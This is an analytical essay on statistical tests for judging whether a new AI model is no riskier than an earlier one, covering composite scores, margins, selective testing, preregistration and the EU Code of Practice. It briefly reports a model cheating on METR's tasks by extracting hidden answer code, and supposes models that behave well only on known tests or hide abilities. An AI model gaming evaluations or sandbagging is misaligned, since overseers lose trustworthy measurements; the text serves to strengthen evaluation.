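In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied how modifying a language model to reduce one risk affects other risks. They applied six published defences to three small models, producing 18 defended models, and added 14 that other researchers had released. They used nine measures, three each for safety, fairness and privacy. These included compliance with illegal requests, agreement with stereotypes, and leakage of email addresses from the training data.

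For each defended model, Meng and colleagues looked at the six measures outside the defence's own category. They compared the defended model with the original in five pairs of runs and applied a two-sided test at the 5% level. They left 26 comparisons out of the totals because the original risk was close to zero and the absolute change was small. The other 166 came out as follows:

| Defended models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No clear change |
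|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 made for the study | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

In half the comparisons, a defence against one risk significantly increased another. Chance alone would produce about four such increases in 166 tests. At least one other risk rose significantly in 29 of the 32 models.

The direction was hard to predict. Fairness defences worsened privacy in 14 of 17 comparisons, but privacy defences improved fairness about as often as they worsened it. The same defence could also have opposite effects on different models. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It raised the risk score for how far a model's judgements about privacy diverge from people's by 28% on the smallest model, but lowered it by 9% and 3% on the other two.

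A composite score can hide a measure that got worse, as it would for that smallest model. Of the six measures outside the defence's target, four improved by between 21% and 94%, one hardly changed and one got 28% worse, yet the plain average improved by 38%. A rule that required five of the six measures to pass would also accept the model if it counted the almost unchanged measure as a pass.

A weak test can also hide the increase. After a version of the Mistral model underwent Safe Unlearning, a method for removing harmful knowledge, its score on direct requests for private information didn't change, but an attack designed to extract training data succeeded 60% more often. Averaging the two measures would understate the increase.

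These results don't show how often a new frontier model becomes riskier in one domain while improving in others. The models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and each defence targeted a single risk, whereas a large developer trains against many at once. The significance tests covered only the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, so a small but consistent change could count as significant. Many of the changes might have been within a sensible margin.

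Still, the study casts doubt on an assumption that some medical statisticians make when they want to relax the strict rule. Tamhane and Dmitrienko call the test's worst case, a treatment that is useless on one endpoint and excellent on several others, clinically implausible because treatments rarely have very different effects on different endpoints. Language models seem to vary more from domain to domain.

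The study also partly supports the reply that a developer can repair the damage. Meng and colleagues identified neurons that pushed the target risk and another risk in opposite directions, and kept the associated parameters fixed while training the defence. In five selected cases, this offset between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase in the other risk while still meeting the defence's original goal. A figure above 100% means the other risk ended up lower than it was before the defence. So at least some of these trade-offs were avoidable, and a rule that accepted the average would have given the developer less reason to look for ways to avoid them.

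### Disputed weights, scales and victims

If experts can't agree on one set of weights, the developer can still use a composite score by requiring it to pass under every set the experts consider reasonable. Because every test must succeed, this is an intersection-union test, so each composite can be tested at the full 5% level. The developer only needs to test the extreme weightings, since any mixture of them has an upper bound no higher than the highest bound among the extremes.

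If the experts disagree so much that any weighting is allowed, some of the allowed weightings put all the weight on a single domain. The rule then becomes the original requirement to pass in every domain. It can therefore permit more trade-off between domains only if people agree more closely on the weights. At present there's little reason to think they would agree closely on how much weight to give deception relative to biology.

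Changing the scale can have the same effect as changing the weights. The table shows the results of the worked example in three ways, all with equal weights.

| Scale | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Deception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Standard errors | −1.14 | −0.49 | 0.00 | +1.44 | −0.05 |
| Percent of the reference's rate | −10.0 | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0 | +4.2 |

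The candidate is slightly safer than the reference in percentage points but riskier in relative terms. On the middle scale, which O'Brien's simple test uses, there is almost no difference. Tamhane and Dmitrienko criticise another global test for depending on scaling in the same way, saying that proving a positive sum of average differences isn't very meaningful.

The middle scale also depends on how many trials are run in each domain, which is a problem for AI evaluations. With 4,000 deception trials instead of 1,000, the same 1.5-point rise would be 2.88 standard errors, and the average would become positive. In a drug trial, every patient normally contributes to every endpoint, so a sponsor can't shift the average this way, but an AI developer can, perhaps unintentionally, by running different numbers of trials in different domains.

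Supporters of aggregation can correctly answer that the right scale is expected harm, and that percentage points and standard errors are poor substitutes. But using that scale requires an estimate of how much harm each point represents. Meng and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across their nine measures because the measures describe different types of behaviour.

The harms also fall on different people. A migraine patient who accepts more nausea for less pain bears both effects, but a company whose new model is more deceptive and less useful to hackers makes its own users worse off and possible victims of cyberattacks better off. If the developer sets the weights, it decides whose losses count for less. Public policy constantly makes such exchanges too, as when a new bypass moves traffic and accidents from one street to another, but an elected or otherwise accountable body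 usually approves the bypass, and the people affected can object.

A composite score also doesn't show which safeguard is needed. A company can block dangerous biology questions with a filter or limit cyber tools to verified customers, but neither measure makes the model more honest. Publishing the domain results beside the composite would fix this, but the composite still wouldn't account for domains that affect one another. A weighted sum would count an improvement in cyber in full, even if the model had also become more deceptive and may have concealed its abilities during the cyber tests.

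### Averages and the worst cases

Expected harm in principle accounts for rare disasters, whereas a hazard rate counts all hazardous outcomes equally. Suppose one model causes 1 unit of harm in 10% of trials and another causes 100 units in 0.1% of trials. Their expected harm is the same, although the second model's hazard rate is one hundredth of the first's. The second model's disaster has a 37% chance of never occurring in a test of 1,000 trials.

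Weighting each outcome by its severity would correct the comparison, and a strict rule based on hazard rates needs the same correction. But the weighted average depends on a few extreme outcomes, so it takes many more trials to estimate. Some people would also object to treating an irreversible catastrophe as interchangeable with many small harms, even if the estimates were accurate.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, propose looking at the worst results separately. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models. Three models, two of which were also among the 11, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. Each harm h runs from 0 to 1. The risk score for an answer is the sum over the four harms

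L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents an infinite score. This composite penalises concentrated harm more than a plain average does. An answer with 0.9 for bias and zero for the rest scores 2.3, while one with 0.225 for each harm scores 1.0, although their averages are the same.

For each model, Abhishek and colleagues report the mean score and the average over the worst 5% of prompts, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk. The two measures rank the 11 models almost identically, with only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changing places. Those two have the closest means among the safer models, 0.463 and 0.449, and their tail scores, 3.50 and 3.78, differ by about 8%. The published table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail.

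Of the kinds of harm compared, factual unreliability had the highest mean score in every model, but for several models bias was more severe in the worst cases. Someone who set the weights from average scores could therefore underweight the harm with the worst outcomes.

Even this tail has about 45 prompts per model, so it can't reveal one-in-a-million failures. The judges' scores are also uncalibrated, and a low score may mean only that a model refused to answer.

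Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding any model whose tail score is above a fixed limit, whatever its average. A developer could add a tail score in each domain as a further endpoint. A better average would then not make up for a worse tail score, but each new endpoint would increase the chance of a false fail.

### No worse anywhere and better somewhere

Another way to credit improvements is to require non-inferiority in every domain and superiority (a demonstrated improvement) in at least one. Spotify's release rule has this form. Tamhane and Logan published a test for this requirement in 2004. The simplest version of their test, like Spotify's rule, divides the error rate among the superiority tests only.

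Tamhane and Dmitrienko illustrate it with an Alzheimer's trial that measured cognition and a clinician's overall impression. The drug passed because both non-inferiority statistics, 3.43 and 2.47, were above the critical value of 1.97, and the larger superiority statistic, 2.45 for cognition, was above its stricter critical value of 2.25. It would have failed a rule requiring superiority on both endpoints, because the superiority statistic for the clinician's impression was only 1.65.

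The candidate in the worked example would fail this rule on deception, and it also lacks a proven improvement. The developer would need about 7,300 biology trials per model to have an 80% chance of proving a true 2-point fall at α/4.

Bloch, Lai and Tubert-Bitter proposed an earlier test in 2001. Its superiority part uses Hotelling's T², which measures how far a set of results is from "no difference" in any direction. For two independent domains and large samples, T² is the sum of the squared changes, each measured in standard errors. Squaring removes the sign, so a rise in risk counts as much as a fall.

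Suppose a candidate matches the reference in biology but is truly 1.5 points more deceptive, and each model has 4,000 trials per domain. If the measured changes equal the true ones, T² is 2.88², or about 8.3, which exceeds the usual 5% cut-off of 6.0. The increase in deception is within the 3-point margin, so both non-inferiority tests succeed. The candidate therefore passes as "better somewhere", although its only real change was an increase in deception.

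A candidate like this would pass about 60% of the time, or about 30% if the rule also required a better measured result in at least one domain. Bloch and colleagues set their cut-off by repeatedly resampling the trial data, so these rates apply to a simplified version of their test. Neither version is monotone, so a worse result can turn a fail into a pass, and neither keeps false passes below the stated rate.

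Perlman and Wu (2004), in *A Note on One-Sided Tests with Multiple Endpoints*, replaced T² with a test for improvements only. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write in *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* that this test has higher power but is harder to compute.

In some of the earlier tests, Tamhane and Logan used resampling to lower the threshold for superiority, because a treatment that must also pass the non-inferiority tests is less likely to pass by luck. Röhmel, Gerlinger and colleagues objected in *On Testing Simultaneously Non‐inferiority in Two Multiple Primary Endpoints* (2006) that this makes the evidence needed to show an improvement depend on the non-inferiority margins, and they could find no good reason why it should. Logan and Tamhane later replied that passing a stricter margin is itself some evidence of superiority.

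Röhmel and colleagues proposed three steps instead, all at the same error rate. The treatment must first be non-inferior on both endpoints, then pass a global test for improvement, and finally show superiority on at least one endpoint. For the global test, they preferred Holm's method or a standardised sum developed by Läuter, because both control false passes whatever the correlation or sample size. The standardised sum had the best power overall, but Tamhane and Dmitrienko note that if only one endpoint improves, even an enormous improvement doesn't guarantee a pass. That could matter for a model whose developer had concentrated on biology.

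Even with all these tests, a candidate can become riskier overall. A candidate that is almost 3 points worse in three domains and 1 point better in the fourth meets the definition, even though its average risk is nearly 2 points higher. A regulator could prevent this by adding the composite as a fifth requirement, with a tighter margin of, say, 1 point. Because the candidate must still pass every test, the cap on false passes stays at 5%. The candidate in the worked example would meet the fifth requirement, with an upper bound of 0.93 points, but would still fail on deception.

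## When the developer chooses the tests, margins and attempts

The earlier sections treat the endpoints, margins and trial numbers as given, but in practice the developer usually chooses them. Which choices help the developer depends on the rule it has to meet. If success on one endpoint is enough, it gains by adding endpoints. The intersection-union test requires success on every endpoint, so the developer gains by leaving endpoints out, merging them or redefining them.

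Honest developers also face pressure to drop tests. With 1,000 trials per domain, a model identical to the reference passes all four tests only about 15% of the time. It would pass about 34% of the time without the cyber test and about 66% without the cyber and biology tests. Dropping the domains with the noisiest results raises the pass rate most, and those domains aren't necessarily the least dangerous.

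### Endpoints and margins chosen after the results

Write S for the set of domains in which the candidate has to pass. If someone fixes S in advance and it includes an unacceptable domain j, then

P(the candidate passes every test in S) ≤ P(Pⱼ) ≤ α.

The first inequality holds only if j stays in S whatever the data show. A developer who can choose S after seeing the results can remove j when test j fails, so an overall pass no longer requires passing that test. The false-pass rate can then approach 100%. For example, if a model lies in every deception trial but is much safer in the other domains, the developer can drop deception and the model would almost always pass the remaining tests. If the developer leaves deception out from the start, the 5% cap still holds, but only for a claim about biology, cyber and autonomy.

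Any one of four late changes would turn the failure in the worked example into a pass, with no new trials.

| Change made after the results | Deception result | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Upper bound 3.2 points, margin 3 | 0.075 |
| Drop deception | None | 0.025 |
| Merge deception with autonomy | Pooled rate rises from 7.5% to 8.25%, upper bound 2.2 | 0.025 |
| Relabel two of the 65 deceptive answers as harmless | Upper bound just under 3 | just under 0.05 |
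| Raise the deception margin to 3.5 | Upper bound 3.2 points, margin 3.5 | 0.027 |

The developer can give a plausible reason for each change. Autonomy and deception could both come under "loss of control", and in two of the 65 answers the model may only have been playing a role. But if graders recheck the candidate's deceptive answers and not the reference's 50, the corrections can only lower the candidate's count.

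In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) set an equivalence margin after seeing their main results. They steer language models that operate software tools by adding a vector to the models' internal activations, and they compare two ways of deriving the vector. They tested whether the two had equivalent effects to within 7 percentage points, a margin that a reviewer had suggested. All five comparisons succeeded, but four would have succeeded with a margin of 5 points, and only one with a margin of 3. Bonás and colleagues rightly label the analysis exploratory and say that nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference is negligible.

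Choosing a margin after seeing the results does less damage to the statistics than dropping an endpoint. The upper bound of 3.2 points on the increase in deception is equally reliable whatever the margin, but there is no longer an independent judgement that an increase of 3.5 points is tolerable. If the developer may set all four margins just above the four bounds, every candidate passes, and if the domains are independent, there is an 18.5% chance that at least one of the bounds is too low.

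### Choosing how to score

The research organisation METR (2026) had a severe version of the scoring problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The endpoint was the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

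METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure and gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gives over 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

A developer who wanted to show that autonomy had not increased would prefer the first figure. The standard rule is reasonable, but it can make a model that cheats more look less capable. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. A release protocol could keep the rule for autonomy and count cheating as an endpoint under deception. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the protocol would also have to keep that wording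 fixed.

The choice of judge can matter nearly as much. Bonás and colleagues had three language models grade the same set of Llama-3.1-70B responses, some from before and some from after a change meant to reduce harmful tool use. The harmful rate fell by 12.4 percentage points according to Grok 4.5, 35.2 according to DeepSeek V4 Flash and 38.6 according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude had rated 54% of the original responses unsafe and Grok only 18%. A developer trying to show that a difference is small would prefer a judge like Grok. Bonás and colleagues had made DeepSeek the primary judge and did not replace its labels with those of the other two.

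### Trying until something passes

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), each exactly at the margin in deception and far safer in the other domains. Each passes 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and with 14 checkpoints it is more than half. Ten fresh runs of a single checkpoint give the same figure. If all ten comparisons use one measurement of the reference, the figure drops to about 25%, because the attempts then tend to pass or fail together.

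Less drastic retries also make false passes more likely. If a developer reruns a failed domain up to twice, the maximum chance of a false pass in that domain rises from 5% to 14%. If the developer instead keeps adding trials to the same run and checks the result after each of ten equal batches, it rises to roughly 17%.

The selected checkpoint's result will also look better than its true performance. If ten checkpoints all have a true deception rate of 8% and each is tested on 1,000 trials, the lowest observed rate will average about 6.7%. The developer can correct this by testing the selected checkpoint again on fresh trials and accepting the new result, whatever it is.

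Small samples give developers an innocent reason to retry. A model identical to the reference has only a 15% chance of passing on the first attempt but about an 80% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An outsider who sees only the final pass can't tell this model from an unacceptable one that passed by chance.

### Evidence of selective testing and reporting

The best-documented case of many private attempts comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard rather than a safety test. Members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

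To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance would produce a gap like this. A company that could publish the higher score would gain those four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

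The size of the effect with many versions is less clear. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed that Meta could select among its versions but not how much it gained by doing so. Several of them worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

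Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts. Using different models in a safety comparison would invalidate the intersection-union test, because if one version passes on biology and another on deception, there may be no version that passes on both.

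Companies can also leave out weak results, which *GardenBench* (2026) describes as a common consequence of letting them choose which benchmarks to publish. Safety results can be missing too. According to *EvalCards* (2025), Google's announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee but didn't disclose the benchmarks or the findings, so readers can't tell whether the findings were good or bad.

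*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides some evidence against the idea that companies train for the benchmarks they publicise or publish only flattering scores. It compared estimates of models' abilities from nine benchmarks whose results leading companies had published with estimates from ten whose results they had not. Either practice should raise the estimates from the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it could still be large enough to matter. The comparison also used capability scores, so it is weak evidence about risk scores, which a developer wants to be low.

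### Which earlier model to compare with

The developer also chooses the reference model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that researchers who claim an improvement usually pick the competing models themselves and rescore them alongside their own. A developer who wants to show that a candidate is no riskier has an incentive to pick the riskiest earlier model that anyone still regards as accepted.

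Replacing the reference after every release causes the drift described earlier, which can reach 15 points over five generations with a 3-point margin. The intersection-union test doesn't prevent this drift, because it can happen in all four domains at once. Drug researchers call it bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software. The endpoints were sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that the software classifies correctly. An update had to be no more than 5 points worse on either endpoint and better on at least one. In the simulation, each update was 2.5 points worse on one endpoint and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Every update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after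 ten of them both endpoints would be 6.25 points below where they started. A policy of comparing each update with the last approved version consistently allowed this decline, even though it required an improvement on at least one endpoint.

A fixed reference stops that drift but can allow large declines after the product has improved. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the updates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved. Comparing each update with the original version gave the worst error rate of the policies tested, apart from approving everything. It came to resemble that policy because almost any decline was acceptable once the software was far better than the original. If developers had cut a model's deception rate from 5% to 1% over several releases, a candidate that went back to 5% would match the original reference while deceiving five times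 as often as the model it replaced.

An old reference model also becomes harder to use. The developer has to keep it running, the tasks it was tested on may leak into later models' training data, and newer models may all reach the top score on tests that suited the old one. A regulator can restrict which reference the developer chooses, as the EU's Code of Practice does, but no single choice solves both problems.

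Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare each update with every version approved so far. The update must pass every comparison, so this is another intersection-union test, and each comparison can run at the full error rate. An AI developer could get most of the benefit by comparing the update with just the original and the latest approved version, which would take eight tests for four domains and lose some power. Also comparing it with the safest accepted model in each domain would guard against slow declines from the best level reached.

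Some evaluations compare a new model with a trend instead of with another model. In an earlier evaluation, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5 and described its time horizon, estimated at 2 hours and 42 minutes, as on trend. A model on a rising trend is more capable than its predecessor, so such a standard allows drift by design. METR's judgement also rested on its previous conclusion that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or models copying themselves and escaping control.

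### Registering the protocol

The most direct remedy is preregistration, in which the developer files the whole procedure with a third party before any results exist. For a release comparison, the filing would have to name the endpoints, tasks, reference, margins, error rates and numbers of trials. It would also have to specify the judge, the prompts, how cheating and unreadable answers are treated, how many attempts are allowed, and what happens if a test breaks down.

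Ordinary preregistration works because the data do not exist yet, but a researcher can run a released language model before registering. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) therefore have researchers commit to a model that nobody has released. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, registers them with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs the analysis on the first model that qualifies.

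Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, language models had to detect AI-written text in scientific reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were publicly available. In the other, they had to identify which of two days people ate less on, although nothing had changed between the days. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, about 73% of the false findings disappeared when the analysis was repeated with the next model. When the researchers registered the experiment and waited for a new model, six of seven false findings disappeared. Even if a dishonest researcher registered the most promising combination, the protocol blocked at least 60% of false findings.

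An unreleased model could serve as the judge in the same way, so that the developer couldn't tune the prompts to a judge that happened to be lenient. The same judge would have to grade both the candidate and the reference. More than a quarter of the false findings survived, however, so this precaution cannot replace a judge known to be accurate. Similarly, if the candidate already exists when the developer registers the protocol, the developer may have tried the tests on it.

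*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows that a study following such a protocol can fail. It tests filters that decide which biology questions an AI assistant should answer. Mahato labels the first study retrospective because its analysis was settled after the data had been inspected, and froze the design of the later ones. One of the later studies tested two filter policies on 104 new pairs of questions. To pass, both policies had to intervene more often on the risky questions than on the harmless ones, and on no more than 20% of the harmless ones, with a total error rate of 5% across all the tests. Both met the first condition, but the upper bounds on their intervention rates for harmless questions were 51.8% and 40.9%, so the study failed.

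Another study was meant to repeat the test with a model from a different company, but that model became unavailable before any data came in. The protocol did not allow a substitute, and Mahato reports the study as incomplete. Filter answers that a computer couldn't read counted against the policy being tested. An AI developer should adopt both rules, because otherwise a missing test has the same effect as dropping an endpoint.

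Registering a test doesn't ensure that the test is good. For example, a developer can register every detail of a deception test that is insensitive. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete documentation as if it showed that an evaluation was rigorous.

### Hidden tasks, logs and error budgets

Suppose the candidate has a true deception rate of 10% but has learned to behave perfectly on half of the test tasks. Its measured rate is then 5%, the same as the reference's, and with 1,000 trials it passes about 92% of the time. Keeping the tasks from the developer prevents this. Singh and colleagues trained models on different data mixtures with the same total budget to measure how much test data can help. When the share of Chatbot Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

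A developer's promise not to train on test tasks is hard to check. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then used its o3 model's results on it in advertising. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI and the benchmark's creator kept the arrangement secret until o3's release, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. An evaluator that holds the tasks and runs the tests itself doesn't have to rely on such a promise.

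It can also keep a log of every run, so readers can see how many attempts came before the pass. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a small number of versions at a time, such as three. Such a log would not include runs on the developer's own computers, so it works best with hidden tasks.

Once the number of attempts is known, the developer can divide the allowed error among them. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5% over ten attempts, the developer can test each one at the 0.5% level. Keeping the same joint power in the four-domain example then takes about 66% more trials in every domain, which raises cyber from about 4,900 trials per model to about 8,200. If the number of attempts is unknown, the developer can use 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and keep halving, and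 the total never exceeds 5%. The later attempts soon become almost impossible to pass, which gives the developer a strong incentive to get the first one right.

Even a large error budget runs out over many years. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so that old attempts eventually stop counting. Their simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds. This limit controlled bio-creep without blocking many more good updates, but some bad approvals still become likely over a long enough period.

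Reusing the same hidden tasks needs a larger correction, because the developer learns from each result. If an evaluator reports one of four grades each time, the developer could submit any of four second models, depending on the first grade, and any of 16 third models, depending on the first two grades. A simple correction has to cover all 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible models. Reporting only a pass or a fail would reduce that to seven. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of them from the FDA, found in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that allowing for the similarity between successive versions lets an evaluator approve substantially more good updates while still controlling errors.

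### How independent the evaluator is

All these measures work better if someone other than the developer runs them, but outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on that information, and METR tells readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

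No leading company appears to have given outside evaluators more than the minimum of 20 business days, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). That may be long enough to run a registered set of tests, but it leaves little time to develop new ones. An evaluator with a fixed set of tasks would need to finish most of its preparation before receiving the candidate model.

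### When threats change faster than protocols

The strongest practical objection to fixed protocols is that they go out of date. If evaluators discover a new kind of cyberattack a week before release, it would be absurd to ignore it because the protocol doesn't mention it. The protocol's statistical guarantees can also stop holding. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of approvals assume that the data come from the same source throughout, so an error budget calculated for last year's attackers may not hold for this year's.

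Developers can meet the objection by separating confirmatory tests, used to decide the registered claim, from exploratory tests, used to look for anything else. An exploratory finding may stop a release but cannot override a failed confirmatory test. This keeps the 5% cap, because adding another way to fail can't make an unacceptable candidate more likely to pass.

Evaluators can add any number of new tests at any time, without correcting for how many they add, as long as the new tests can only count against the candidate. Adding tests does, however, lead to more false fails. A search through hundreds of behaviours will probably turn up some alarming differences by chance, so evaluators should repeat a surprising result on fresh trials before they block a release over it. If the difference appears again, that behaviour can become an endpoint in the next protocol. Removing an endpoint or relaxing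 a margin should also wait for the next protocol, with the reason recorded.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) proposes a less strict approach. It accepts that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and suggests that they publish in advance what kind of results would indicate a substantial increase in risk, while remaining free to revise their interpretation later. This would be useful because readers could see when a developer had changed its interpretation. But if the developer can revise the rule after seeing the results, the chance of wrongly declaring a model no riskier is no longer capped at 5%.

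When METR's planned test of GPT-5.6 Sol broke down, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That may well be correct, but under a registered non-inferiority test, a developer in the same position would have to report that it had failed to show that the model was no riskier in autonomy.

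## How current rules and developers' reports compare models across domains

The European Union already has a rule with nearly the form of an intersection-union test, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The rule governs how much outside scrutiny a model gets if its developer can show that it is about as safe as an earlier one, not whether the developer may release it.

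Companies sign the Code voluntarily to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Signatories must assess at least four "specified systemic risks":

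- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model helps people to carry out attacks or cause accidents;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

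Developers must also look for other risks, for example to fundamental rights or public health, so a model may have more than four domains. The Code's categories don't match those of the worked example one to one. Autonomy and deception both fall under loss of control, which makes it easy to merge them into one endpoint. Deception also falls under manipulation.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer has to test for each risk, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The overall risk has to be acceptable too. These are absolute standards, so a developer can't release a dangerous model just because the previous one was equally dangerous. The Code leaves the method for judging overall risk to the developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, mentions combining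 likelihood and impact as one option.

### Which earlier models can serve as the reference

The comparison comes in when the developer wants to skip parts of this process. A candidate counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well enough with a "safe reference model". To be the reference for a particular risk, a model has to meet three requirements:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report delivered to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these developers.
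- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The option for older models is generous because it lets a model serve as a reference without ever going through the Code's assessment. The lead drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced models already on the EU market, so all three could qualify. This matters less as time passes, because a candidate can't be noticeably more capable than its reference. By late 2026, only a fairly weak new model could use one of these three.

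The knowledge requirement excludes most competitors' models, so in practice the comparison is mostly with the developer's own earlier models. In its text, the European Commission assumes that developers know enough about their own models. To use another developer's model, they need all the information required for the full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training).

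A model is a reference "with regard to a systemic risk", which seems to allow a different reference for each risk. Suppose one earlier model has hazard rates of 20% in biology and 10% in cyber, and another has 5% and 30%. A candidate with 20% and 30% matches the first model in biology and the second in cyber, but it is 20 points worse than the first in cyber and 15 points worse than the second in biology. It could qualify for both risks even though it is less safe overall than either earlier model. The candidate's general capabilities would still have to be no higher than those of either reference, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

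The Code's glossary specifies that "model" means a single version in comparisons between models. A developer therefore can't take its biology results from a heavily filtered version and its cyber results from another, at least within one comparison.

It is less clear whether the reference model's risk can drift upwards over successive releases. A model that qualified as similarly safe may have skipped parts of the full assessment. If that makes its assessment incomplete, it can't become a reference, and the chain of comparisons stops after one step. If the developer may call the assessment complete because it did everything that still applied, the chain can continue through any number of releases.

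### Every benchmark has to pass

With a reference in place, the candidate has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- **Scenarios:** the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- **Benchmarks:** the candidate's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that bring no material increase in risk.
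- **Known differences:** the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to believe that the risk has risen.

The word "all" gives the benchmark condition its intersection-union form. Write sᵢ for the candidate's true score on benchmark i and rᵢ for the reference's. Then:

- null hypothesis: sᵢ > rᵢ for at least one benchmark;
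- alternative hypothesis: sᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every benchmark.

If minor increases are allowed, rᵢ becomes rᵢ + Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is the largest increase that would not materially raise risk. As with any intersection-union test, a gain on one benchmark can't compensate for a failure on another, and the developer can test each benchmark at the full error rate. The same all-must-pass structure includes the other two conditions, although they depend on judgement and have no error rates.

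Because the condition includes general capabilities, a new flagship model will rarely qualify. The rule is more useful for a cheaper or smaller model released after a more capable one. A model that was better at ordinary office work but no better at anything dangerous would not qualify, unless the developer could argue that the increase was minor and brought no material risk. That is a drawback, but there is a reason to include general capabilities. Tests for specific dangers can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, and a rise in general capability is a sign that such an ability may exist.

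The benchmark condition covers only capabilities. A model's tendency to deceive, as opposed to its ability, is considered under the condition about known differences. This reverses the burden of proof, because a developer with poor tests for deception will know of fewer differences. The developer still has to evaluate the model's propensities as part of its own assessment, but the comparison doesn't require it to show that the candidate deceives no more often than the reference.

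### Two margins that point in opposite directions

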